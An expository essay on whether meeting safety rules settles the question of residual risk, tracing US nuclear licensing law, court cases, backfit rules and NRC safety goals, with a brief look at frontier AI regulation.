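# Whether Regulatory Compliance Settles the Question of Residual Risk, from Nuclear Licensing to Frontier AI

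## What compliance, a licence and residual risk mean

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the required safety measures are in place. Every licensed hazard carries some, and regulators know this when they grant the licence. A reactor that meets all of its regulator's requirements can still release radioactive material, and an airliner with a valid certificate can still crash. The question is whether regulators must still consider the remaining risk once a plant or product meets the rules. Courts, agencies and legislatures have answered it differently for nuclear power, air pollution, aviation and workplace safety, and lawmakers now face it for the most capable AI models.

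### Rules, licences and compliance

A rule is a binding instruction, fixed in advance, about what people must do or what result they must reach. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how American federal agencies work, defines an agency's rule as a statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Because of this future effect, people who write safety rules must judge plants that nobody has built yet, using what is known at the time.

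A licence is official permission to build, operate or sell. Under the same Act, permits, certificates, approvals and registrations are also licences, and licensing includes suspending, revoking and amending them as well as granting them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) likewise describes licensing as a requirement to obtain authorisation before offering a good or service and to maintain that authorisation afterwards. So the regulator still has power over a plant after issuing the licence, whether or not it has a duty to use that power.

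A licence can involve a lot of judgment when there are few rules, as it did for the early American reactors. Walker (2000) recounts in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* that, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a utility first obtained a construction permit on the strength of its safety analysis. It received a licence to load fuel and begin operation only after the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the regulator, had found that the finished plant met the safety requirements. The AEC had too little experience with reactors to write standards for every part of the engineering, so compliance could not settle much, and the AEC judged applications case by case. In 1956 the chairman of its panel of outside experts told a congressional committee that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

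The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor licensing, defined compliance and safety in a short memorandum to its staff, *Staff Requirements* (1997). Compliance "simply means meeting applicable regulatory requirements". The commissioners wrote that, in practice, people deem an activity safe if they judge its perceived risks to be acceptable. A plant that complies may still need further measures if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known one is substantially more likely. The NRC can also let a plant keep running despite breaking a requirement, if this poses no undue risk. The commissioners told the staff to modify or remove any requirements that had no safety benefit. Compliance is therefore evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on the requirement.

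The usual definitions of risk come from technical standards bodies. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards organisations for people drafting safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail, but they cannot determine by measurement whether that failure rate is tolerable.

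The guide also warns that the public tends to hear "safe" as protection from all hazards, when it means protection from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. This is easy to forget when reading an operator's tidy table of residual risks. IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk*, an entry in a glossary for the drilling industry, reproduces a standard definition with the note that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". The table lists only what somebody thought of. (German law keeps the term for something narrower, the remainder that the public has to accept.)

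### Rules about design, results and process

How much a regulator can infer from compliance depends on what the rule demands. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work that they govern. A technology-based rule governs what the firm does by prescribing a design or an action, such as the thickness of a pressure vessel's wall. A performance-based rule governs output. It sets a result, such as a ceiling on emissions, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule governs planning by requiring the firm to look for its own hazards, choose its own controls and check that they work.

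Meat processing is the clearest example of a process rule. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Under this system, a firm charts its production process and assesses what could go wrong at each stage. It identifies the points where it can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, sets its own limit for each, decides how often to check, and writes down what it will do when a check fails. The department offers examples of hazards and responses but doesn't require any particular one. The firm does not need government approval for its plan beforehand, but inspectors can later find the plan inadequate, and a firm that ships contaminated food can be in violation even if its paperwork is in order. American workplace regulators adopted a similar scheme for chemical plants in 1992, eight years after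 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people.

Compliance shows something different under each type of rule. Under a design rule, an inspector can usually confirm that the prescribed part is there, but the inspection does not test the rule-maker's assumption that the part is good enough. A result rule comes closer to what the public cares about, but it works only for measurable results, and catastrophic accidents are too rare to measure plant by plant. Compliance with a process rule shows that the firm has looked for hazards and made a plan. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), an American study that drew on pipelines and offshore drilling, points out that such rules do not require a firm to demonstrate any reduction in major accidents. Regulators presume that steady attention to risk makes accidents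 less likely, even where nobody can prove it. They still have good reason to use process rules, because in complex industries many dangers arise from interactions that are peculiar to one site and unknown to the regulator.

What compliance means depends partly on who assessed the risk. ISO/IEC told standards committees to decide at the outset whether to assess specific, known hazards themselves or leave the manufacturer to assess whatever hazards it identifies. A compliant product relies on the committee's judgment in the first case and the manufacturer's in the second, and a regulator who treats the two as equally reassuring is making a mistake.

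Most industries are subject to more than one type of rule. The National Academies observed that the commands governing an industry, from statutes to court decisions, can include hundreds of regulations of differing design. "The plant complies" may therefore mean that its pipe walls meet the specification, its emissions are under a ceiling and its managers have a plan on file, which are three quite different grounds for confidence.

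### The risks that compliance can leave

Some residual risk is *tolerated risk*, which rule-makers leave on purpose. A rule-maker who sets a limit above zero has usually decided that the last increment of safety costs too much, or that the activity is worth a small danger. For example, both sides in *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), a federal appeals case in the D.C. Circuit over the Maine Yankee reactor, agreed that American radiation limits reflected a judgment that the benefits warranted what the AEC regarded as extremely small risks to the public. When a tolerated risk leads to an accident, nobody has overlooked it, though one can still think that the rule-maker set the limit in the wrong place.

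*Case-specific risk* arises when a standard is adequate for a class as a whole but not for a particular member of it. A flood standard that suits most riverside plants may be too weak for one that sits below an old dam. That plant can meet a sound standard and still leave people downstream in more danger than the rule-maker accepted.

An *unforeseen hazard* is missing from the rules because nobody had thought of it when they were written. *Scientific error* occurs when the rule-maker considered the right hazard but misjudged its size. David Bazelon, the chief judge in the Maine Yankee case, worried about both in a separate opinion. He feared that scientists might be unaware of entire categories of harm, or that the permitted doses might do the expected kind of damage on a far greater scale.

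These distinctions matter because the risks are discovered in different ways. The rule-maker knows about tolerated risk from the start. A careful review of the individual plant can reveal a case-specific risk before the regulator issues the licence. Unforeseen hazards and scientific errors tend to emerge later, through accidents or new research. An error in the science behind a rule affects every plant under that rule at once, and inspectors will not find it by checking compliance, because they are only checking whether plants follow the rule.

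### A hundred compliant facilities

Tolerated risk can look negligible in one licence and much less so across an industry. Suppose that a rule permits each facility a yearly chance *p* of a serious release of 1 in 100,000, and that every facility runs exactly at that limit. If releases are independent of one another, the chance of at least one release over *N* facility-years (the number of facilities times the years each one runs) is

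$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{N}$$

One facility running for 40 years has about a 0.04% chance of a release, or 1 in 2,500. A hundred facilities accumulate 4,000 facility-years over the same period, and the chance that at least one of them has a release is about 4%. For 1,000 facilities, it is about 33%. These probabilities apply even when every facility complies throughout and nobody makes an error.

An official deciding on a single licence sees the 1 in 2,500 figure but not the 33%, which applies to all the licences together. Only the people who set the limit could have considered the 33%, and only if they had some idea how many facilities would eventually be built. A limit that was reasonable for a dozen plants may be worth reviewing when there are a thousand, even if no plant has become more dangerous.

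The 4% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the facilities' risks are independent, which fails if the science behind the rule is wrong, because the same error affects every facility. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the science is wrong and the true yearly risk at each of the 100 facilities is 100 times the permitted figure. If so, a release somewhere within 40 years is close to certain (about 98%). Averaging over the two possibilities gives an overall chance of roughly 13%, more than three times the original 4%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the rule is mistaken.

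A clean record would not quickly show whether the science was wrong. If the true risk were 100 times too high, the 100 facilities together would average one release every ten years, and the chance of no releases in a given decade would still be about 37%. Someone who began with a 10% suspicion that the science was wrong should still have a suspicion of about 4% after a decade without a release. These numbers are invented, but for rare and severe accidents, evidence about whether a rule was any good does arrive slowly, even though compliance is visible at once.

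### Four possible answers

A legal system can treat compliance as settling whether the residual risk is acceptable. Under this approach, the rule-maker has already weighed the risk for everyone, and the licensing official checks only that the applicant conforms. Anyone who thinks the remaining danger is too great should ask for a different rule. Firms know what is required of them, and regulators do the difficult analysis once. But nobody considers the risks specific to a case, and unforeseen hazards and scientific errors go unaddressed until someone amends the rule.

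A softer version treats compliance as settling the question unless someone shows otherwise. The NRC adopted this presumption of safety in its 1997 memorandum. Under it, compliance "presumptively" assures adequate protection, the level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires, but the agency can demand more when new information justifies it. The effect of such a presumption depends almost entirely on who has to produce the contrary evidence and how much they need. If nobody can meet that burden, the presumption is hard to tell apart from a flat statement that compliance is enough.

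The law can instead require the regulator to weigh each plant's remaining risk against its benefits, or against the cost of reducing that risk, even if the plant meets every rule. In *York Comm. for a Safe Env't v. NRC* (1975), the D.C. Circuit sent a Pennsylvania reactor case back to the NRC for an individual assessment of the costs and benefits of reducing exposure to radioactive iodine. Such a weighing reopens the question of tolerated risk and lets the regulator consider case-specific risk. But it repeats work that the rule-maker may have done well, and it cannot account for hazards that nobody has thought of.

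The remaining possibility is a general safety duty that continues whatever the detailed rules say. The National Academies class general duties and liability together as a fourth design of regulation, which targets the harm itself and leaves the means open. Such a duty shifts attention from the regulator to the operator, who cannot defend an avoidable accident simply by producing a certificate. In principle it covers hazards that the rule-maker missed. In practice its coverage depends on what the operator could have known, because a duty confined to recognisable hazards does not cover a danger that nobody could recognise.

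The answers can coexist. A regulator might presume a compliant plant is safe when it grants the licence, while the operator remains under a general duty for as long as the plant runs. Disputes often start because one party relies on the presumption and the other on the duty.

The question now arises for frontier AI models, general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, because governments have begun to impose safety requirements on their developers. Yet *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are still at an early stage and that specific rules can quickly go out of date. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) calls fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic for AI and favours management-based rules. Compliance with such rules would show that a developer had looked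 for dangers and planned for them, but not how much risk remained.

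## Compliance as a presumption of safety

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires more than compliance with the rules for a reactor to receive an operating licence. The agency must find that the finished plant conforms to the application, the Act and the agency's rules, and that its operation will adequately protect the public. It can also refuse the licence if somebody shows good cause. The Act does not specify whether finding that a plant meets the safety rules also counts as finding it safe, or whether the agency must still examine the risk those rules allow. American courts settled on a presumption that a compliant plant is safe, which leaves open how an objector can overcome that presumption in practice.

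### The breeder reactor near Detroit

The first contested licensing case under the Act reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The Power Reactor Development Company wanted to build an experimental fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts had been noncommittal at best about the reactor's safety, but the AEC issued a provisional construction permit in August 1956. Three labour unions challenged the permit. After long hearings, the AEC found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. It put off a definitive finding until the company had a final design and applied to operate the plant. The unions argued that the definitive finding had to come before construction.

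The Court sided with the AEC on timing but required the agency to make "a positive finding" of adequate protection before the reactor ran. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, interpreted the Act to mean that the AEC was expected to set out by regulation what public safety requires. He treated a finding that the reactor would comply with the Act and the regulations as equivalent to a finding that the public would be adequately protected. His example of good cause for refusing a licence was a showing by the unions that the reactor "may not be reasonably safe". This is more or less the later presumption that conformity counts as protection, with opponents given a chance to prove otherwise.

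Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, argued in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, the momentum would be on its side, and that "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The majority replied that the company was building at its own risk and that the AEC had no authority to take the investment into account. But Douglas was predicting how officials would behave, so a legal limit on what they may consider doesn't really answer him. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit conceded that the same worry "may have practical force in some instances", but it still refused to presume that the agency would neglect its duty. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980), a note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, quotes the opinion.

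### Maine Yankee: the facts both sides accepted

*Citizens for Safe Power* tested whether compliance was enough, because the opponents of the Maine Yankee reactor, near Wiscasset, Maine, conceded almost everything else. The opponents were Citizens for Safe Power and the Audubon Naturalist Council. The AEC held one hearing on radiological safety and another, in September 1972, on environmental effects, then granted a licence to run the reactor at full power for 40 years.

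The parties had signed a stipulation, a statement of facts that both sides accept for the purposes of the case. As the D.C. Circuit recounted, the opponents agreed that the plant met the Act and all the AEC's rules and would continue to do so. Its routine discharges would be a small fraction of what the rules permitted. A person who spent an entire year at the site boundary would receive about as much radiation as on one return flight between New York and Los Angeles. The average American received around 200 millirems (thousandths of a rem, a unit for the estimated biological effect of radiation) a year from all sources, many times the dose at the boundary. The parties agreed that, based on what was then known, any risk from the discharges was not substantial.

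The parties also stipulated that no experiment had shown whether doses within the AEC's limits caused harm. People had been releasing man-made radiation for less than half a century, and ill effects might take a very long time to appear. The only question the parties left open was whether the plant could operate without endangering public health and safety, and the agency had to conclude that it could before issuing the licence.

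The Act and the regulations required the AEC to find that the plant had been built, and would run, in conformity with the Act and the rules, and that the licence would not be "inimical" to public health and safety. The regulations also required reasonable assurance that the plant could operate without endangering the public. The opponents argued that, under the Act, some risk was expected to remain even at a plant in full conformity, so the agency had to make specific findings on whether that risk was acceptable. At oral argument they contended that it had to make the safety findings independently of its own safety rules. Their position has some force, because if conformity proves the other findings, it is hard to see why the law lists them separately. The NRC has also continued to describe compliance and the absence of danger to the public as separate considerations in licensing.

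The opponents asked the court to order the AEC to reopen the record and prepare a better environmental statement. They wanted the reactor limited to 75% of full power in the meantime, but did not ask for the plant to be closed.

### What the court held

The AEC's Licensing Board, which heard the case first, refused to weigh the remaining risk against the benefits under the Atomic Energy Act because it said this would mean second-guessing both Congress and the Commission. The Appeal Board agreed that compliance entitled the Licensing Board to find adequate protection. It dismissed the stipulated risks on the basis of "an implicit Commission judgment" that they were too low to pose a meaningful threat. It also thought the dispute made no practical difference, because the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions,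 required the same weighing. The Appeal Board did that weighing and concluded that the area's need for electricity outweighed the chance that a very small addition to background radiation would be worse than expected.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the licence on a narrow ground. It held that the Atomic Energy Act and the regulations did not require a separate, formal weighing of residual risks against benefits when three conditions were met: the agency had made the ultimate findings the Act called for, the plant complied with safety rules that nobody had properly challenged, and the agency had already explicitly weighed the risks and benefits in its environmental review. The court said that repeating the work that had gone into the rules would be pointless without some evidence that a particular plant presented risks the rule-makers had not considered.

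The judges rejected the broader claim that whatever meets the rules is safe. They called it "unreasonable to suppose that risks are automatically acceptable" merely because a plant will conform to the basic safety standards. They read the Appeal Board's decision to mean only that the agency *may* find a complying plant safe if nothing in the particular case indicates otherwise, subject to the environmental weighing. The court also disagreed with the government's suggestion that the opponents' only remedy was to seek a change in the rules. The opponents were too late to attack the radiation standards in this proceeding, but they could have tried to show that special circumstances made the remaining risk at Maine Yankee unacceptable, which they had not done.

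It is less clear how the court would have ruled if the environmental review had not weighed the risks. The court said that the two statutes belong together and mentioned weighing requirements "already implicit" in the Atomic Energy Act, but it did not say what they are. A lawyer who cites the case to argue that compliance is enough therefore leaves out one of the conditions the court relied on.

The court also argued that if the mere possibility of later bad news were enough to send a licence back, the AEC would have to refuse every reactor until the science was settled, which might never happen. That seems right as far as it goes. The court's reasoning is weaker when it adds that such possibilities "might run also in the opposite direction", meaning that radiation might prove less harmful than expected, because errors in the two directions do not cancel out. In the invented example of a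 hundred facilities, the possibility of a hundredfold underestimate raised the chance of a release to about 13%. Adding an equal chance of a hundredfold *overestimate* would lower that by less than half a percentage point. An agency that takes scientific uncertainty seriously should therefore worry more than its best estimate suggests, although this doesn't settle how much of that worry it should act on in any one licence.

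### Bazelon's reservations

Chief Judge Bazelon agreed that the licence should stand, but he did not want the court to endorse the idea that compliance with existing rules is enough to find a plant safe whenever nobody has produced evidence of special risk. He voted to uphold this licence because the agency had examined the residual radiation in its environmental review and found that it did not endanger the public. He wrote that he would not otherwise have approved of relying on the rules.

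His reason was that the science could be wrong. Nobody at Maine Yankee disputed how much radiation the plant would release or how dangerous scientists then believed it to be, but he thought present knowledge might be "simply wrong or blind". An objector would find it very hard to expose such a mistake in a licensing hearing, because the evidence for it may not exist yet.

Bazelon also worried about the cost of rebutting the presumption, which public interest groups often cannot afford. He quoted his own earlier warning that bad and outdated rules will survive if private citizens must produce evidence beyond their means before an agency will look past a rule. In a footnote he pointed to a 1974 statute that let the Federal Trade Commission reimburse the costs of people who took part in its rulemaking, up to a total of $1 million a year. He also mentioned the possibility of a consortium of universities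 whose professors and students would do some of the fact-finding.

The opponents argued that the agency should have considered a licence shorter than 40 years. Bazelon was sympathetic but thought suspension was probably a better tool. The agency could suspend a licence if it was shown "reason to believe" that the plant was more dangerous than assumed at licensing, or if scientists came to regard previously accepted releases as harmful. He wanted a low threshold because a running plant has customers, and shutting it down is far harder than blocking a proposed one. This is close to Douglas's point about momentum, applied to the whole life of the plant.

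Suspension lets regulators act on evidence that arrives after the licensing hearing. But a low threshold for suspension won't help until there is evidence that meets it.

### Why the same court required a weighing at Peach Bottom

Earlier that month, in *York Committee for a Safe Environment v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), a different panel of the D.C. Circuit had ordered the kind of individual weighing that the Maine Yankee opponents wanted. The case concerned the Peach Bottom reactor in Pennsylvania. The AEC's regulations required operators to keep radioactive releases "as low as practicable", taking into account the state of technology, the cost of improvements, the benefits to public health and safety, and the use of atomic energy in the public interest.

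The AEC had tried to define "as low as practicable" numerically. An interim guide for its staff and applicants treated radioactive iodine releases as low enough if they gave a thyroid dose of no more than 15 millirems a year. The dose was calculated for a one-year-old child who drank a litre of milk a day from cows grazing on the pasture nearest the site. Peach Bottom's dose was below 15 millirems, so the AEC held that its releases were as low as practicable.

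The court found this inconsistent with the AEC's own regulation. Technology and the national interest in atomic energy might be the same for every reactor at a given time, but the health effects of a release and the cost of reducing it presumably vary from one plant to another. No fixed level above zero could therefore satisfy the standard in every case. A new rule, adopted while the case was under way, supported this reading. It kept numerical guides for iodine but also required the applicant to go on adding proven equipment for as long as the reduction in dose was worth the cost. Until the agency adopted better values, the rule priced each man-rem at $1,000. (A man-rem is a unit of total dose, found by adding up the doses of everyone exposed, in this case the population within 50 miles.) If an item of equipment costs *C* dollars and would avoid *D* man-rems, the operator must install it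 when

$$1000 \times D > C$$

Suppose a filter costs $60,000 over its life. If it would avoid 80 man-rems, valued at $1,000 each, it is worth $80,000 and the plant must have it, even though the plant already meets the numerical guide. At a remote site where the filter would avoid only 20 man-rems, the plant does not need it.

The court sent the case back so the agency could do this analysis for Peach Bottom, and left the licence in force in the meantime because the releases were already low.

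The two decisions are compatible, although they look opposed. The opponents of Maine Yankee had stipulated, in almost the exact words of the regulation, that the plant's discharges appeared to be as low as practicably achievable. That conceded the point on which the York Committee won. The Peach Bottom case was about what a plant has to do to comply, and the Maine Yankee case was about what the agency may infer once a plant does. So the people who write a rule largely determine how far the presumption can replace judgment about an individual plant. If they set a fixed number, the agency can stop once the plant meets it, but if they require discharges to be "as low as practicable", the agency has to make that judgment to decide whether the plant complies.

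### Who has to prove what

In a licensing case the applicant has to prove that its plant complies. Once it has, lawyers speak of the "burden of going forward", which is the task of producing enough evidence to keep an issue alive. At Peach Bottom the AEC had shifted that burden to the opponents as soon as the plant met the 15-millirem guideline, which left them to show that further controls were practicable. The D.C. Circuit thought this inappropriate, because the company and the agency's staff had the cost and dose figures readily to hand and the opponents did not. It also rejected a ruling that the opponents had to prove that chemical discharges from Peach Bottom and a neighbouring reactor would add up to something harmful. Suggesting a danger for the board to consider did not make them responsible for proving it. (The error made no difference, since the board had found on good evidence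 that nobody would be able to detect any combined effect.)

The judges came close to Bazelon's view on funding. They thought it "unrealistic" to expect public interest litigants to pay for the kind of evidence these cases ordinarily need, but they did not rule on the request for financial help because the NRC was still considering it.

An objector who accepts that a plant complies with a rule but argues that the rule is inadequate for that plant faces a much stricter procedure. The Maine Yankee Licensing Board had referred the opponents to an early version of this procedure, section 2.758 of the NRC's old rules. *Consideration of Commission rules and regulations in adjudicatory proceedings*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), gives the text of that section's successor, section 2.335, as of July 2026. Under section 2.335, nobody may challenge a licensing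 rule in a hearing through evidence, argument or discovery (the process for obtaining an opponent's documents and testimony) without first obtaining a waiver.

The only ground for a waiver is that special circumstances in the case mean that applying the rule "would not serve the purposes for which the rule or regulation was adopted". Neighbours of the riverside plant that meets the flood standard but sits below an old dam would file a petition with an affidavit describing the dam and explaining why the flood rule would fail in its purpose there. The company could reply with its own affidavit. The presiding officer would then decide whether the neighbours had made a *prima facie* showing, meaning one that would be enough if nobody answered it. If they hadn't, the matter would end there, with no evidence, discovery or cross-examination. If they had, the presiding officer could not grant the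 waiver but would have to refer the question to the Commissioners, who could waive the rule, refuse or order further proceedings.

The neighbours need a detailed affidavit before they can demand the documents that might support it. Anyone can see an old dam, but a weakness in the plant's own design may appear only in the company's files. The affidavit requirement saves the agency from relitigating its rules in every case, but it works best for objectors who already know what is wrong.

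The waiver rule may also allow fewer challenges than the D.C. Circuit described. The court spoke of an objector showing that risks within the limits were unacceptable because special circumstances left no justification for taking them. That argument could apply to a plant whose electricity nobody needed, since the radiation limits are based on the assumption that a plant's benefits are worth a small risk. Under section 2.335, the objector would have to show that such a plant defeats the purpose of the radiation rule, which is harder to argue if the plant keeps its releases within the limits.

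The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Massachusetts v. NRC* describes a later dispute over emergency plans for the Seabrook reactor, in which the NRC excluded testimony about the radiation doses that specific hypothetical accidents might cause. The court upheld the exclusion because the licensing board only had to check whether the plans conformed to the planning standards, which made evidence of how badly an accident could hurt people irrelevant to whether the plans were adequate.

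Objectors may also soon have less time to prepare. In March 2026 the NRC published *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to speed up hearings on disputed applications, which it linked to a presidential order directing the agency to finish licensing within 12 to 18 months. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an American think tank that supports advanced reactors, listed 20 October 2026 as the date for the final rule. A separate change, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), took effect on 15 May and concerns the hearings that the Atomic Energy Act requires for certain licences. *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the NRC rescinded regulations that called for specific environmental findings at those hearings.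 The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of a separate safety weighing at Maine Yankee partly because it could read the environmental findings, and future judges may have fewer such findings to rely on.

### Objections that apply to every reactor

The exception for special circumstances covers only risks particular to a plant, so it is almost no help in challenging an error in the science behind a rule. For example, an objector who argues that the permitted dose is ten times too high for everyone can't use the exception, because that objection applies to every plant.

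*Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* argues that the NRC handled known but unsolved engineering problems in much the same way. Its staff could label a problem "generic", meaning common to a whole type of reactor, and leave it to be resolved outside individual licensing cases. Under a 1977 Appeal Board decision, an objector who wanted to raise such a problem had to show that it had a connection to the particular plant beyond its importance for plants in general. Perversely, the more widespread a danger was, the harder it became to raise in a hearing. The NRC reviewed more than a hundred of these issues and classed only seventeen as unresolved safety issues. If no objector raised a problem, the Appeal Board would accept any plausible reasons the staff gave for letting a plant go ahead.

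The note concludes that the presumption had become "irrebuttable". That goes too far as a statement of law, because *Citizens for Safe Power* had kept the route through special circumstances open and Peach Bottom's opponents had won by arguing about what the rules meant. It more fairly describes the position of someone who accepts that a plant complies but believes that all such plants are too dangerous. That person has to ask the agency for a new rule, as section 2.335 states.

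The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold a rulemaking on whether highly radioactive waste could be disposed of permanently and safely, and to issue no more operating licences until it found that it could. No accepted plan for permanent disposal existed, but the NRC refused the request. The Second Circuit upheld that refusal in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

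The NRC held that it checked each plant's arrangements for storing spent fuel temporarily, and that for permanent disposal it needed only to be "reasonably confident" that a safe method would be available in time. It called this an implicit finding. Neither the Act's provision on licence applications nor the matching regulation required any information about permanent disposal, so a reactor could comply with every rule without anyone having examined the question in its case. At Maine Yankee the implicit judgment at least lay behind a published radiation limit that people could dispute, whereas here it rested on the agency's confidence in a government programme that aimed to have a working repository by 1985 and did not meet that goal.

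The Second Circuit relied mainly on Congress's record on nuclear waste. Legislators had held hearings on the subject in 1959, before the NRC's predecessor had licensed the commercial plants then under construction, and had returned to it almost every year. In 1973 and 1974 they declined campaigners' requests to halt licensing until the waste problem was solved. If Congress had meant to require a finding on disposal before licensing, the court wrote, "the silence from Capitol Hill has been deafening". This record is good evidence that Congress was willing to let reactors run without a repository, but it does not show that the waste would be safe, and the court did not claim that it did. The court held that the NRC had not acted arbitrarily in refusing the petition, and that turning the group's concerns into law was a job for Congress.

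## What a regulator may demand above adequate protection

The presumption that a compliant plant is safe applies when the NRC grants a licence, but the agency may later learn something new and want the plant to do more. Nuclear lawyers call a new demand on an approved plant a *backfit*. Under American law, the NRC must require any backfit needed for adequate protection, whatever it costs. Above that level, the agency may require an improvement only if the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the expense.

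### How the courts separated the two levels

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American utilities faced a stream of new requirements for plants they had already built or designed. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the NRC needed to define backfitting more precisely, because people disagreed about what counted. It also thought a utility should have to adopt a new staff position only if a designated official had imposed it, with a documented analysis showing a substantial increase in protection. In 1985 the NRC adopted a backfit rule that covered new or amended regulations, and new staff interpretations of old ones, that it imposed after approving a plant's construction.

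The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American group that campaigns on nuclear safety, challenged the rule because it seemed to let the NRC reject a measure as too expensive even when a plant needed it for adequate protection. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The court held that, under section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. Section 161 separately lets the agency set standards that protect health or minimise danger to life and property. The court read this as a power to go beyond adequate protection and held that the NRC may consider cost when using it, although UCS had wanted cost excluded there too.

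The NRC issued a revised rule in 1988. According to the NRC's guide to backfitting, the agency will not consider economic costs when it ensures, defines or redefines adequate protection, or when it makes a plant comply with existing requirements. UCS sued again, arguing that the NRC could still let cost influence a standard it had never defined. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989) and allowed the agency to define "adequate protection" case by case. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) describes the court as upholding the rule's facial validity, which means the rule is lawful as written, though somebody could still challenge a particular use of it.

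UCS had a point about the missing definition of adequate protection. An official who classes a measure as necessary for adequate protection can impose it without showing that its benefits justify its cost, which is tempting when the measure seems right but does poorly in a cost-benefit analysis. But utilities then cannot avoid the measure by arguing that it is too expensive, which gives officials a reason to keep the category small. Adequate protection has no numerical threshold, so a court can review the NRC's reasons but has little to measure them against.

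### What the backfit rule requires

Under section 50.109 of its regulations, the NRC must ordinarily find that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at the plant concerned, before ordering it. The NRC must consider the change in risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, the costs of installation, operation and downtime, and whether extra equipment would complicate the plant enough to make it less safe.

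The NRC can skip this analysis when it is making a plant comply with its licence, the rules or the operator's written commitments, when it is taking action that adequate protection requires, or when it is defining or redefining what level of protection counts as adequate. It must document its reasons in each case. If a plant lacks adequate protection, the NRC must order the backfit. Where several methods would work, the operator can usually choose among them. If the NRC has to choose, it may consider cost, as long as the method achieves the required protection.

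Suppose new rainfall data show that the riverside plant below the old dam faces a higher flood than its licence assumed. If the NRC concludes that the plant no longer has adequate protection, it must order a remedy, even if a new flood wall costs $100 million. If it concludes that the plant is still adequately protected but could be safer, it can require the wall only if the wall would substantially increase safety and the increase would justify the cost. The flood is equally likely in either case, but in the second the rule puts the burden of proof on those in the agency who want to reduce a risk it has already tolerated.

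### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC did publish numbers for how safe reactors ought to be, in a policy statement of August 1986, but it made them goals and not licence conditions. The two general goals are that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of generating electricity. The NRC then set two numerical objectives:

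- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the objective works out at about 5 in 10 million a year.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. That works out at about 2 in a million a year.

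The statement also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The agency later adopted a benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core is damaged. If a hundred reactors each had exactly that risk, the chance of at least one damaged core over 40 years would be about one in three.

A plant can miss these goals and still provide adequate protection. Regulators mainly use them to judge whether an improvement above that level is worth pursuing. Both numerical objectives count only deaths among people living near a plant, which is a serious limitation. The 2011 Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes, but it would barely count against the first objective because nobody died of acute radiation sickness.

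### Pricing an improvement

To compare a safety gain with its cost, the NRC converts avoided radiation into dollars. Suppose a modification would lower the yearly frequency of a severe accident by one in a million, the accident would give the surrounding population a total dose of 5 million person-rem (the newer name for the man-rem), and the plant has 20 years left to run. The modification averts

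$$10^{-6} \times 5{,}000{,}000 \times 20 = 100 \text{ person-rem}$$

The NRC's value, which it last revised in 2022, is about $5,200 per person-rem. The agency multiplied the value of a statistical life, about $9 million, by the chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer, about 5.8 in 10,000. Without discounting, the avoided radiation is therefore worth

$$100 \times \$5{,}200 = \$520{,}000$$

A modification that costs $200,000, perhaps a spare pump with training for the crew, passes the cost test. One that costs $3 million, such as rebuilding part of a wall, fails because it costs almost six times the $520,000 benefit. A full analysis would also count the other costs that avoiding the accident would save, including property damage, site cleanup and replacement electricity, and would usually discount future benefits. At 7% a year, the $520,000 shrinks to about $275,000, still more than the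 $200,000 modification costs.

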